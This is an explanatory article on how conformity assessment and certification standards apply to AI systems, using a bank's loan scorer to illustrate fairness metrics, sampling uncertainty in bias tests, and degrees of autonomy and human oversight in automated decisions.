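# How AI assurance and certification treat bias and autonomous decisions

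## What do assurance, audit and certification of an AI system mean?

AI assurance is the practice of using evidence to give people justified confidence that a stated claim about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, is true. People often need it when buying a system. Suppose a bank is considering a system for scoring loan applicants, and the company selling it holds a certificate for its AI work. The bank's risk department asks whether the certificate establishes that the system treats comparable applicants alike, whatever their sex or age, and that the bank can let it refuse a loan without a member of staff looking at the file. The certificate may not establish either. To understand why, the bank needs a vocabulary that standards writers first compiled for ordinary manufactured goods.

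### The basic terms

The international reference for that vocabulary is ISO/IEC 17000, a joint publication of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In the current edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the central term is conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, and it can be detailed or general. The bank could therefore be assessed against a requirement as detailed as "approval rates for men and women must not differ by more than five percentage points" or as general as "the company must consider how its systems affect different groups". An assessor can find that a company fulfils the general requirement without anyone having computed an approval rate.

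An audit is one way of gathering the evidence. The auditor obtains relevant information and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. Testing is narrower and follows a procedure to determine one or more characteristics of the thing under test. A reviewer then decides whether the results show that the requirements are met. If they do, the assessor can issue a statement saying so, which ISO/IEC calls attestation. Certification is attestation by an independent third party, which ISO also describes as written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The statement conveys assurance but is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, so a bank that wants a guarantee has to write one into its contract with the seller.

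Accreditation is formal recognition by a national accreditation body that a certification body or laboratory is competent to carry out specific activities. A firm accredited to certify information security has not thereby shown that it can assess AI. The international association of accreditation bodies is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which took over the roles of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories on 1 January 2026, according to *Global ACI*, a notice from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

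ISO does not issue certificates, so no company can truthfully call itself "certified by ISO". Certification bodies do not have to be accredited. ISO cautions that an unaccredited body is not necessarily disreputable, but the buyer then has no independent confirmation that the body is competent. The bank can check an accredited certificate in IAF CertSearch, a global database, or ask the body that issued it.

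### Who does the checking

Three kinds of party can carry out a conformity assessment. The first party is the organisation that provides the object being assessed, or is itself that object. A second party, such as the bank, has a user's interest in the object. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

If the seller hires a consultancy to audit its scoring system and controls that work, the result is still a first-party audit, even though an outside firm carried it out. ISO/IEC lists regulators who enforce product law for consumers among its examples of second parties, because they represent the interests of users. A first party's resulting statement is called a declaration and a third party's is called a certificate, but a second party's has no name of its own.

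A certifier's independence is also limited because the client it judges pays it. ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Conformity assessment* (2015), the standard for bodies that certify management systems, acknowledges this as a potential threat to impartiality. It also lists the threats of reviewing one's own work, growing too familiar with a client, and intimidation. Certification bodies must document such threats, show how they remove or reduce them, and refuse the work where a relationship makes the threat unacceptable.

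However, a third-party finding is not always the most useful one. The bank has records of its past applicants that an outside certifier may never see. The bank can learn more about bias in its own lending from a modest test on those records than from an independent certificate about something else.

### What an assessment is about

Every assessment has an object, which ISO/IEC defines as the entity to which the requirements apply. It can be a product, a process, a service, a set of data, a design, a claim, a person, an organisation, or a combination of these. A finding about one object does not apply to another, so a sound certificate for the competence of the seller's chief data scientist, or for the seller's procedures, does not show that the scoring system is good.

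Industry has long worked with this distinction under ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a communiqué that IAF (2019) later replaced with one for management systems generally, states that the requirements apply to an organisation's quality management system and not to its products. Certification does not imply that a product is superior or that the product itself has been certified. The two bodies did expect certification to give customers confidence that the organisation consistently supplies goods that meet their requirements and the law. But this is confidence in the organisation's ability, and individual products may still fail.

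Certifiers' rules on logos distinguish between certifying a management system and certifying a product. DNV's *Use of certification marks* bars clients from putting the mark for a certified management system on a product or its packaging, or on test reports and certificates they issue to others. Bureau Veritas, another large certifier, tells clients that their certification "does not certify attributes of a specific product or service". If the bank finds such a mark used to suggest that the scoring system itself is certified, the seller is probably breaking its own certifier's rules.

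There is still a good argument for examining processes. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies on conformity assessment for AI, describes how assessors of medical software under earlier EU directives expected manufacturers to operate a full quality assurance system. Their reason was that nobody can test software exhaustively, so checks on the finished product give too little assurance. The same is true of a credit scorer, which will receive combinations of income, employment and debt that no test set contains. This is a good reason to want evidence about how the company develops and monitors its software, although that evidence does not measure the scores themselves.

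### The standards for assessors

The rules that assessors follow depend on the object being assessed. CEN-CENELEC arranges these rules in five levels. Level 5 contains the requirements on the object itself, level 4 the additional rules for assessing a particular field, and level 3 the general rules for each type of assessment. Level 2 covers the activities for which an assessor needs accreditation, and level 1 covers the accreditation bodies. Two certificates can therefore rest on the same accreditation system and look equally credible but differ at level 3, where certifiers of management systems and certifiers of products work to different standards.

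Bodies that certify management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to pursue its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for one that governs AI. Certification demonstrates that the management system conforms to the requirements, is effectively implemented, and can consistently achieve the organisation's own "stated policy and objectives". Auditors work from samples, so ISO/IEC warns that an audit cannot guarantee complete conformity. The certified organisation remains responsible for achieving the intended results.

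ISO/IEC 17065 is the equivalent for bodies that certify products, processes and services. CEN-CENELEC identifies it as the preferred standard where third parties assess systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. A certificate of this type can cover the scoring system itself, but its strength depends on the scheme, which is the set of rules that fixes the requirements and the method. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the text of the standard, describes some schemes that combine initial testing with an assessment of the supplier's quality management and later checks on samples from production and the open market. Other schemes rely on initial and repeat tests, and some include only type testing, the examination of a representative specimen. A type test with no follow-up goes out of date quickly when the software's maker retrains it every few months.

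Laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025. They report results, such as an error rate for each age group, which relate only to the item tested. A laboratory may add an opinion on whether a result meets a requirement, but the test report does not have to include one.

ISO/IEC 17029 is for bodies that check claims through verification or validation, which ISO/IEC distinguishes by time. Verification confirms the truth of a claim about past events or existing results, such as "in 2025 the system approved men and women at rates within three points of each other". Validation confirms the plausibility of a claim about a future use, such as "the system will perform equally well for this bank's customers". Bureau Veritas forbids clients to present either outcome as certification of a product, process, system or person.

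The word "validated" in a sales brochure also needs care because validation has two meanings. In prEN 18286, a European draft standard for AI quality management, it means verification against requirements that are adequate for the intended purpose. Machine-learning engineers, however, use "validation data" to mean the examples they use to tune a model. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), includes a note distinguishing the two meanings.

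Software buyers also encounter SOC 2 reports, which come from the American accountancy profession rather than ISO. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions, so it gives a careful reader more information than a one-page certificate. SOC 2 is an attestation report, not a certificate, because the accountant can issue it with a qualified or even an adverse opinion. None of its five categories covers equal treatment of groups of people.

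| Document | Rules for the assessor | Object | What the bank can learn about the scoring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The seller's policies, roles and procedures | How the seller manages such systems, with no result for this one |
| Product certificate | ISO/IEC 17065 | The product within the certificate's scope | That it met the scheme's requirements, which may or may not cover bias |
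| Test report | ISO/IEC 17025 | The item in the laboratory | Measured values, and a verdict only if there was a limit to apply |
| Verification or validation statement | ISO/IEC 17029 | A claim | That a reported result is true, or an expected one plausible |
| SOC 2 report | US accountants' attestation standards | A service company's controls | Whether controls such as those on security were sound |

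### Terms for the system and the people around it

EU law distinguishes the provider of an AI system from its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the bank's purchase, the seller is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds a scorer for its own use is both. According to a note in the draft from CEN-CENELEC, a deployer can in certain circumstances count as the provider of a system it did not develop.

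Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats certain people or groups, or in how well it performs for them. It is unwanted when it is unfair or unlawful. In standards for assessors, however, freedom from bias means that the assessor is impartial. An audit that is free of bias in this sense may not have examined bias in lending at all.

An autonomous decision is an output that takes effect before a person reviews it. If a bank's system scores an application and emails a refusal within a minute, the decision is autonomous, even if the applicant can complain and a clerk can reverse it the following week. The clerk's power to reverse it is part of human oversight, which covers the arrangements that let a person understand, disregard, override, reverse or stop a system. A bank can therefore have both autonomous decisions and human oversight, and documenting the oversight does not show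 that the decisions are good.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. For the bank, the claim might be that the current version of the scorer gives equally creditworthy men and women the same chance of a personal loan, within a stated margin. The evidence might be a test on last year's applications. The bank would then have to explain why last year's applicants resemble next year's and why the test measured the right difference. Unlike a certificate, which gives only a verdict, an assurance case shows the reasoning, so a sceptical reader can find the weak step. If the bank starts using the scorer for small-business loans, readers can see which step no longer holds.

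### Three questions to put to a certificate

*What did the assessor examine?* The bank can check the certificate's scope, which is the range of objects or characteristics it covers. A provider's certificate may cover only one office or one product line. In the European draft, the scope of a quality management system includes the set of AI systems under it, so the bank can ask whether its scorer is among them. Even if it is, the certificate is for the management system rather than the scorer itself.

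An acceptance threshold is the numerical limit that a test result must meet for the system to pass. The underlying rules often don't set one. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) follows the path from law through standards, assessment procedures and measuring tools to certification, and reports that standardised assessment procedures are among the missing pieces. Regulators may require a fairness assessment without specifying the method or the benchmark, so evaluations can be inconsistent. Some published procedures do exist, for example for measuring how accurately a model classifies. The paper tries out its proposed framework on two case studies but does not survey certificates in use. Still, it gives the bank reason to ask who chose the threshold, and whether it was the provider.

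An assessment of an AI system applies to a particular version in a particular setting. Under the EU definitions that CEN-CENELEC reproduces, a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, and some systems can adapt after deployment. A change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment counts as a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Suppose a bank is buying a system to assess loan applicants, and the provider's evidence comes from an earlier version tested on credit-card applicants in another country. That evidence may be correct, but the bank would still need a test of the version it is buying, on people like its own loan applicants.

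## How is bias measured, and what would show that it is managed?

A bank that tests a loan scorer for bias on its own applicants must first choose a measure. It can compare approval rates for women and men, rejection rates among the women and men who would have repaid, or repayment rates among those approved. The same system can look fair on one measure and unfair on another, and the international documents on bias leave the choice to the bank.

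The main reference is ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021), which separates bias from fairness. Bias in the broad sense means treating people differently, and every scorer needs some of it, because a scorer that treated everybody alike would give everybody the same score. Fairness concerns the effects on people. ISO/IEC declines to define it because ideas of fairness vary between cultures, generations and political opinions. A policy can also be unbiased and still seem unfair, as when it rejects every applicant, including the qualified ones.

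### Where bias enters

ISO/IEC traces unwanted bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions, and human thinking often affects the other two. Data is the obvious place for the bank to start. If the provider trained its scorer mainly on salaried people in large cities, it may score farmers and the self-employed less accurately. Gaps in the records can also cause bias when they are more common for one group. ISO/IEC gives the example of medical histories, which tend to be less complete for patients whose care is fragmented, making predictions about them worse.

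Labels can be wrong even when the data covers everyone. A label is the recorded answer from which a system learns, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". ISO/IEC describes systems that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. Their developers have records of arrests and convictions, not of crimes, so if the police arrest one group too readily, the system will overestimate that group's risk. The developers also don't know whether prisoners who were denied parole would have reoffended. Similarly, a lender knows which of its borrowers repaid, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

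Design choices can introduce bias even when the data is sound. A CV screener that favours years of continuous service disadvantages people returning from caring for a relative. Thresholds can widen a gap. In one ISO/IEC example, a dataset with 60% men and 40% women leads to a model that represents them as 80% and 20%. Deleting sex from the inputs often does not help, because other inputs, called proxies, carry the same information indirectly. Titles and occupations can reveal sex, and postcodes can reveal race and income.

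Bias can also arise once a system is in use. Staff may show automation bias, accepting a machine's recommendation over better information of their own. The bank may move the scorer to a new market, or the link between income and repayment may shift over time. ISO/IEC warns that a system can pass an audit and later drift out of conformity, especially if later data comes from a different process.

A search for one of these sources of bias is unlikely to uncover the others, so it makes sense to measure the system's outputs for each group. This can reveal a difference between groups whatever its cause, though finding the cause is then a separate task.

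### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

In the formulas, A is the applicant's group, and m and n are any two groups. Y is 1 if the applicant is in fact creditworthy and 0 if not. Ŷ is 1 if the system approves the loan and 0 if it refuses. P( … | … ) is the probability of what comes before the bar among the people described after it.

Selection-rate parity, which ISO/IEC calls demographic parity, means that the system approves the same share of each group:

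P(Ŷ = 1 | A = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = n)

The bank can check this from its decisions alone. But the measure doesn't account for which applicants were creditworthy, so a system could satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and at random among women.

Equal error rates, or equalized odds, means that the system makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = n), for y = 0 and y = 1

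When y = 1, the formula compares true positive rates, the shares of creditworthy people whom the system approves. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of creditworthy people it rejects. When y = 0, the formula compares false positive rates (FPR), the shares of uncreditworthy people who get a loan anyway. An organisation can also require only the true positive rates to be equal, which is called equality of opportunity, or only the false positive rates, which is called predictive equality.

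Calibration applies to a score and not to a yes-or-no decision. If S is the predicted probability of repayment, then a score is calibrated in both groups when

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = m) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = n) = s, for every score s

If a credit score is calibrated for both women and men, nine in ten people with a score of 0.9 repay in each group. A related measure for decisions is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy. Equal PPV means that an approval is equally reliable in each group. A calibrated score does not guarantee equal PPV, because one group's approved applicants may have scores clustered just above the cut-off.

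ISO/IEC works through an invented lender that chose selection-rate parity as its only test and allowed a difference of one percentage point. Its system gave these results for 100 immigrants and 100 other applicants:

| | Immigrants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 80 | 70 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 65 | 65 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 5 | 5 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 70% |
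| True positive rate | 81% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 17% |
| Positive predictive value | 93% | 93% |

The system passes the test of equal approval rates, but it refuses 15 of the 80 creditworthy immigrants and only 5 of the 70 other creditworthy applicants. ISO/IEC notes that the system fails every other fairness test in its report and leaves the lender open to accusations of discrimination. However, approvals are equally reliable in the two groups, though ISO/IEC does not list this among its fairness metrics. Using the same 200 applications, a lender could therefore defend the system on two measures, while a rejected immigrant could challenge it on two others.

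### An impact ratio and its uncertainty

The most familiar summary of selection rates is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the bank also uses software to shortlist job applicants, and the software selects 42 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. The impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

Another 200 applicants would give a somewhat different figure, so the ratio needs an interval around it. A common method works with the ratio's natural logarithm, whose standard error is

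√[(1 − 0.42)/42 + (1 − 0.60)/60] ≈ 0.143

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.93. With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to 0.045 and the interval narrows to about 0.64 to 0.76.

US employment practice usually compares the ratio with 0.8, the four-fifths guideline. The smaller sample is good evidence that the software favours men, because the whole interval lies below 1. But that interval includes 0.8, so only the larger sample can show whether the ratio is below the guideline. At these selection rates, the bank would need about 440 applicants in each group to bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.8.

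Sample size becomes a greater problem when the bank looks at combinations of characteristics. ISO/IEC points out that a system can be unbiased for sex and for race separately and still be biased against one combination of the two. A test with 1,000 women may include only 40 from a particular ethnic minority. Their impact ratio could look alarming or reassuring largely by chance, and readers can't judge whether it does if the audit reports the ratio without a confidence interval.

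The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In another of ISO/IEC's invented examples, a lender's system refuses 20% of immigrants and 10% of others. The lender had agreed beforehand to accept a difference of no more than two percentage points, so it rejects the system. Immigrants are twice as likely as others to be refused, but the approval rates are 80% and 90%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.89, above the four-fifths threshold.

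The four-fifths rule is now losing its official standing. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. One of those bodies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, has approved a final rule to rescind the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote on 8 December 2026 was 2–1 and covered the four-fifths rule.

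The dispute behind the vote is about how the law should treat unequal outcomes. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice that falls more heavily on one group can be unlawful even if the employer meant no harm. The Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that it protects qualified workers of every background because it makes employers show that a screening device measures what the job requires. She regards it as one of the few existing tools for holding users of automated hiring systems to account.

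The vote does not repeal the statute, and TrustList reports that liability for disparate impact remains. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC had also said that the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines. New York City's rules on audits of hiring software use the impact ratio too, so the calculation is still worth doing. But a ratio of 0.81 was never proof of fairness, and 0.8 now has less authority as a cut-off than when many audit templates adopted it.

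### Why the measures conflict

A bank might hope to avoid choosing by requiring equal selection rates, equal error rates and equally reliable approvals all at once. Usually it cannot have them. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to an identity that links the error rates in any group to p, the group's base rate, which here is the share of applicants who are creditworthy:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

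The identity follows from counting. Out of N applicants, Np are creditworthy, and the system approves Np(1 − FNR) of them. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken approvals for each correct one. Multiplying the number of correct approvals by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the N(1 − p) uncreditworthy applicants gives the false positive rate.

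Suppose a system has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people are creditworthy. The system approves 400 of them and mistakenly approves 100 others, so its false positive rate is 100/500, or 0.20. In the second group, 200 people are creditworthy. The system approves 160 of them and mistakenly approves 40 others, so its false positive rate is 40/800, or 0.05. This difference can't be removed while PPV and FNR stay equal across the groups, because it follows from their base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. The approval rates are 50% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.40.

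The bank could instead require equal error rates, with an FNR and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups. The system would then approve 320 people in the second group, of whom only 160 are creditworthy, so 50% of approvals there would be correct, against 80% in the first group. If the bank required equal approval rates and approved 500 people in each group, at least 300 of those approved in the second group would not be creditworthy. A system could meet all three requirements at once if the base rates were equal, but a lender can seldom count on that. A system that made no mistakes would have equal error rates and equally reliable approvals, but it would still approve 50% of the first group and 20% of the second.

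Which inequality is least bad depends on who is harmed by a mistake. A refused applicant loses a home or a business, while a borrower who defaults ends up in debt and the bank loses money. In ISO/IEC's example of the two-point margin, the lender considers refusing creditworthy people the more serious error, so it tests for equality of opportunity as well as equal approval rates. Another lender could reasonably give more weight to defaults.

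People may also disagree about whether to trust the base rates. If the second group has a lower recorded rate of repayment because lenders used to charge it higher interest, a system whose approvals are equally reliable for both groups will carry the effects of that treatment forward. Those who think the bank should help correct this will prefer selection-rate parity, while those who think a lender should only predict repayment will not. A test can measure each gap precisely, but choosing which gap matters is a value judgement, which the law may already have made in part.

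### What the ISO/IEC documents ask of an organisation

TR 24027 is guidance and mostly describes what an organisation can do. Before development starts, the organisation identifies the laws that apply, the people the system will affect and the data it will use, preferably with help from social scientists and lawyers as well as engineers. ISO/IEC says it is not enough to list affected groups without hearing from them. The organisation also decides which groups to compare, which metrics to use and why, and how large a difference it will accept.

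After training, evaluators examine the training data for imbalances and check a sample of the labels. They look for unwanted correlations between the inputs and the outputs, then use outside data, such as census figures by postcode, to find bias that works through proxies. Next, different kinds of user try the system, and testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Once the system is in operation, the organisation keeps measuring bias and publishes the results for separate groups and for combinations of them.

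The companion document, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), is a technical specification (TS 12791) that contains actual requirements. Classification means sorting cases into categories, such as approve and refuse, and regression means predicting a quantity, such as a likely loss. The final draft went to a vote in June 2024, and ISO/IEC published the specification that October with the same clause headings as the draft.

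Under the final draft, an organisation must identify stakeholders throughout development, and whoever deploys the system must consider the people it makes decisions about. The organisation must record its requirements on bias and the conditions in which it expects the system to work. For a speech recogniser, these might include both native and non-native speakers.

Sellers must also give information about aspects of the system that can affect bias, such as the choice of algorithm and unrepresentative samples. If they withhold anything, they must state how much and justify it. A bank could use this clause in negotiations, since "the model is proprietary" would not by itself be a sufficient answer.

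The organisation must then document its data sources, assess the risks to groups that bias could harm, and treat those risks. Test data must be representative and separate from the training data. A lender may have deliberately kept sex out of its training data, so the ISO/IEC draft's solution is to hold it as separate metadata, which the tester can use to compare women and men but the scorer never uses. Without some such arrangement, a company could truthfully say it had found no difference between groups when it had no way to test for one.

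Testing covers the data, the model and the whole system. Testing the whole system matters because people can introduce bias through a form, a screen or a step in preparing the data, even when the model is sound. Testers must compare how correct the outputs are for different groups and try extreme inputs for each group at risk. The organisation must plan the tests in writing, and the test report must state when to repeat them. After launch, the organisation must keep suitable logs and keep checking that its measures against bias still work.

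Neither ISO/IEC TR 24027 nor the draft of ISO/IEC TS 12791 sets an acceptance threshold. TR 24027 allows a system to count as sufficiently fair if the differences between groups are small enough, but it doesn't specify the margin. Its limits of one and two percentage points are part of invented examples. The draft of TS 12791 requires the organisation to set and justify its tolerances before it evaluates the system, and to express any criteria for outputs in numbers. The organisation must also name the stakeholders who took part in the decision and record whether they are satisfied with how the system operates.

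There is a fair case for letting providers set their own limits, since a gap of two points might be trivial in film recommendations and serious in cancer screening. But two providers can then follow the same procedure while one allows a gap of one point and the other a gap of ten. Because providers must set the limit in advance, they can't measure the gap first and then declare it acceptable, but a buyer still has to find out what the limit was. The European standards bodies are drafting their own standard on bias, prEN 18283, to support the EU AI Act.

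ISO/IEC's examples also leave out sampling error. In the example with the two-point margin, the lender's retrained system approves 88 of 100 immigrants and 90 of 100 others, and so counts as unbiased. If those were real samples, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 11 points against immigrants to 7 points in their favour. The true gap could therefore be as large as the one that led the lender to reject the first version.

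### How far the methods reach language models

Bias is harder to measure and manage in language models because they produce text and often come from a company that does not know how they will be used. ISO/IEC published TR 24027 in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and that edition is still current. TS 12791 covers only classification and regression, although its final draft has one short paragraph on testing generative systems.

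The older methods still work when an organisation uses a language model as a classifier. If a bank's model reads CVs and answers "interview" or "reject", the bank can count the answers for women and men and calculate an impact ratio. If it later learns how the people it interviewed performed, it can also estimate some error rates.

Bias is harder to measure when the model writes a summary of a candidate or decides what to ask next. A summary can't be counted as a true or false positive, so the tester first has to choose a property to measure, such as the number of skills the summary mentions. TR 24027 lists stereotyping, demeaning language and the failure to represent a group at all among the harms that people may see as unfair, and comparing approval rates doesn't reveal any of them.

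For generative systems, ISO/IEC recommends benchmarks, prompts that swap one demographic group for another, and prompts with very little context, such as the single word "leader". The benchmarks it names include BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when the facts are unclear, and Winogender, which tests how models link pronouns to occupations. Such benchmarks help to compare models, but they give the bank only indirect evidence about its own recruitment, which uses longer documents and the bank's own instructions.

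*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific approach to finding bias in services that match people to jobs. In these services, a chatbot may interview a candidate and turn the conversation into a list of skills. Two people with the same ability can describe it with different confidence, vocabulary or fluency. If the model is more likely to detect skills that are described assertively, it may record fewer for a modest candidate or for one writing in a second language, and checking the ranking of profiles later would not recover the missing skills.

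Forster and colleagues propose two tests for this stage. The first is a distributional audit, in which the tester records how historical data assigns each skill or cluster of skills to different groups and flags large deviations. In their hypothetical example, 87% of "cleaning" assignments go to female-coded profiles and 91% of "electrical engineering" assignments go to male-coded ones, even where both skills appear in the same interview. The second is a counterfactual test, in which the tester swaps only the gendered words in a transcript and runs the model again. A consistent difference in the extracted skills suggests that the model is the source of the bias.

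The counterfactual test doesn't need a correct answer, because the tester only compares two outputs. But a language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, so the tester also has to repeat the unchanged transcripts to learn how much variation is noise. A clean result rules out bias only from the signals the tester changed, so a model that gives the same answer for "he" and "she" may still be affected by dialect, a school or a gap in employment.

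In the proposed framework, some findings would stop a profile or a recommendation until someone had corrected it, and smaller ones would go into a log used in setting later fairness limits. This is more concrete than a general promise to monitor bias, but the framework is a design for governing such a service and doesn't provide a pass mark that a buyer could apply to any language model. The case for testing itself is stronger, because Forster and colleagues cite earlier audits in which technical tests exposed problems in subgroups that a document review might have missed.

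### Evidence that bias is managed

An organisation that claims to manage bias needs evidence that it measured a difference that matters, acted on what it found, and will notice if the difference returns. For the bank's loan scorer, that evidence might look like this (the figures are invented).

The bank chooses equality of opportunity between women and men as its main metric, because it considers refusing reliable borrowers the most harmful error. It records this reason and the names of the people who agreed to it. Before testing, it sets a limit of three percentage points on the difference between women's and men's true positive rates. It also records approval rates and false positive rates, so that a reader who would have chosen a different metric can see the trade-offs.

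In the first test, the system approves 1,840 of 2,000 creditworthy men (92%) and 1,740 of 2,000 creditworthy women (87%). The gap is 5 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.1 to 6.9, so the system fails. The bank repeats the comparison by age and by combinations of age and sex, and marks the subgroups that are too small to support a conclusion.

An investigation finds that the scorer penalises breaks in employment. The provider removes that input and retrains the model, and the bank runs a new test on applicants whose records were not used in the retraining. The system approves 3,660 of 4,000 men (91.5%) and 3,600 of 4,000 women (90%). The remaining gap is 1.5 points, with an interval of about 0.2 to 2.8. The whole interval is within the limit, so the claim holds. With only 2,000 people in each group, the same percentages would have given an interval reaching 3.3 points, and the bank could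 not have made the claim.

The record should state that a gap probably remains. It should also state that the labels are incomplete, because the bank knows who was creditworthy only among people it lent to. The test therefore leaves out applicants whom the bank's earlier procedures refused. If those procedures were harder on women, the true gap may be larger than 1.5 points. The bank could reduce this uncertainty by lending to a small random sample of applicants near the cut-off and tracking whether they repay, but that costs money and some of the borrowers will have trouble repaying.

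Finally, the bank needs a retest plan with dates, triggers and a person responsible. It might repeat the test every six months and whenever the provider retrains the model, the bank changes the cut-off, or the mix of applicants shifts by more than a stated amount. Repayment takes years to observe, so the bank would check approval rates every month as an early warning and decide in advance how large a change would require it to suspend the scorer.

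## What would show that a system can be trusted to decide without a person?

A bank with good evidence about bias in its loan scorer must still decide whether the scorer may refuse applicants before anyone has looked at their files. A scorer can treat women and men alike and still make serious mistakes with both. The bank needs to know how often the scorer fails when deciding alone, and how many of those failures staff would have caught.

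### Degrees of autonomy

A system with the least autonomy only advises, as when it gives a loan officer a score and the officer decides. With more autonomy, the system drafts a refusal, which takes effect only after an officer has reviewed it. With still more, it sends the refusal itself, and the bank can reverse it later. A system with the most autonomy acts at once and nobody can undo the result in time, as when payment software releases an instant transfer to a fraudster who withdraws the money within a minute.

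Suppliers often describe the person's role instead of the system's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A person on the loop protects an applicant only if there is time to intervene before the harm happens, and a person over the loop may never see an individual case. How much protection a person in the loop provides depends on their workload. An officer who has to approve 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may end up approving the system's decisions without really reviewing them.

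How much autonomy is reasonable depends on the decision, so a bank might let the same scoring system decide on small overdrafts but only advise on mortgages. The bank can tolerate more mistakes if it can correct them, provided it can show that it finds them. But most decisions can be reversed only for a while. An applicant who loses a house two weeks after being refused a mortgage gains little if the bank withdraws the refusal a week later.

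The faster a system acts, the less a person can contribute. Nobody can review a bank transfer that takes half a second, so the bank has to rely on tests before launch and on automatic limits, such as a cap on the amount. The stakes depend on the number of decisions as well as the harm from each one. If one decision in 10,000 is a serious failure, a bank that makes 200,000 automatic decisions a year should expect about 20 such failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the failures are unwanted overdraft offers or emptied accounts.

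| Degree of autonomy | When a person can act | What the bank mainly has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Before deciding | Officers decide better with the advice than without it |
| Deciding with review | Before the decision takes effect | Reviewers catch bad drafts at their real workload |
| Deciding with a chance to reverse | Afterwards, for a limited time | The bank finds and corrects mistakes before the harm becomes permanent |
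| Acting at once | Before launch, or to prevent further cases | Serious failures are rare enough to accept, and automatic limits contain them |

### The evidence for letting a system decide

A scorer produces a number, and the operating threshold is the cut-off that turns the number into a decision. A bank can rely on a scorer's error rates only if the tester measured them at the threshold the bank will use. Suppose a provider tests its scorer on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 8,000 repaid. With a cut-off of 0.6, the scorer refuses 400 of those who repaid and approves 500 of those who did not, so it is right 91% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.7, it refuses 900 of those who repaid and approves 250 of those who did not, so it is right 88.5% of the time. Accuracy falls by only 2.5 percentage points, but wrongful refusals more than double.

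Many lenders would use two cut-offs, with the system approving applicants above the higher one and refusing those below the lower one, and an officer deciding the rest. The bank then needs to know the error rates among the cases the system decides alone, and what share of all cases those are, since a system can achieve very low error rates by referring nearly everything to staff.

The evidence also has to state the operating conditions. For the loan scorer, these might be personal loans of up to €20,000, applicants with at least twelve months of bank records, and version 4.2 of the software. It helps if the software can check these conditions for each application, because testers can then submit applications that break each condition and count how many the system passes to an officer instead of scoring. Refusing the loan is not a safe response to an unfamiliar case, because it harms the applicant.

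This is harder with an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, because developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions. The paper adds that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour is too expensive for most deployers, and concludes that people must supervise agents while they run. A bank can also reduce how much it has to test by withholding permissions. An agent with no access to the payment system can't send money, whatever steps it takes.

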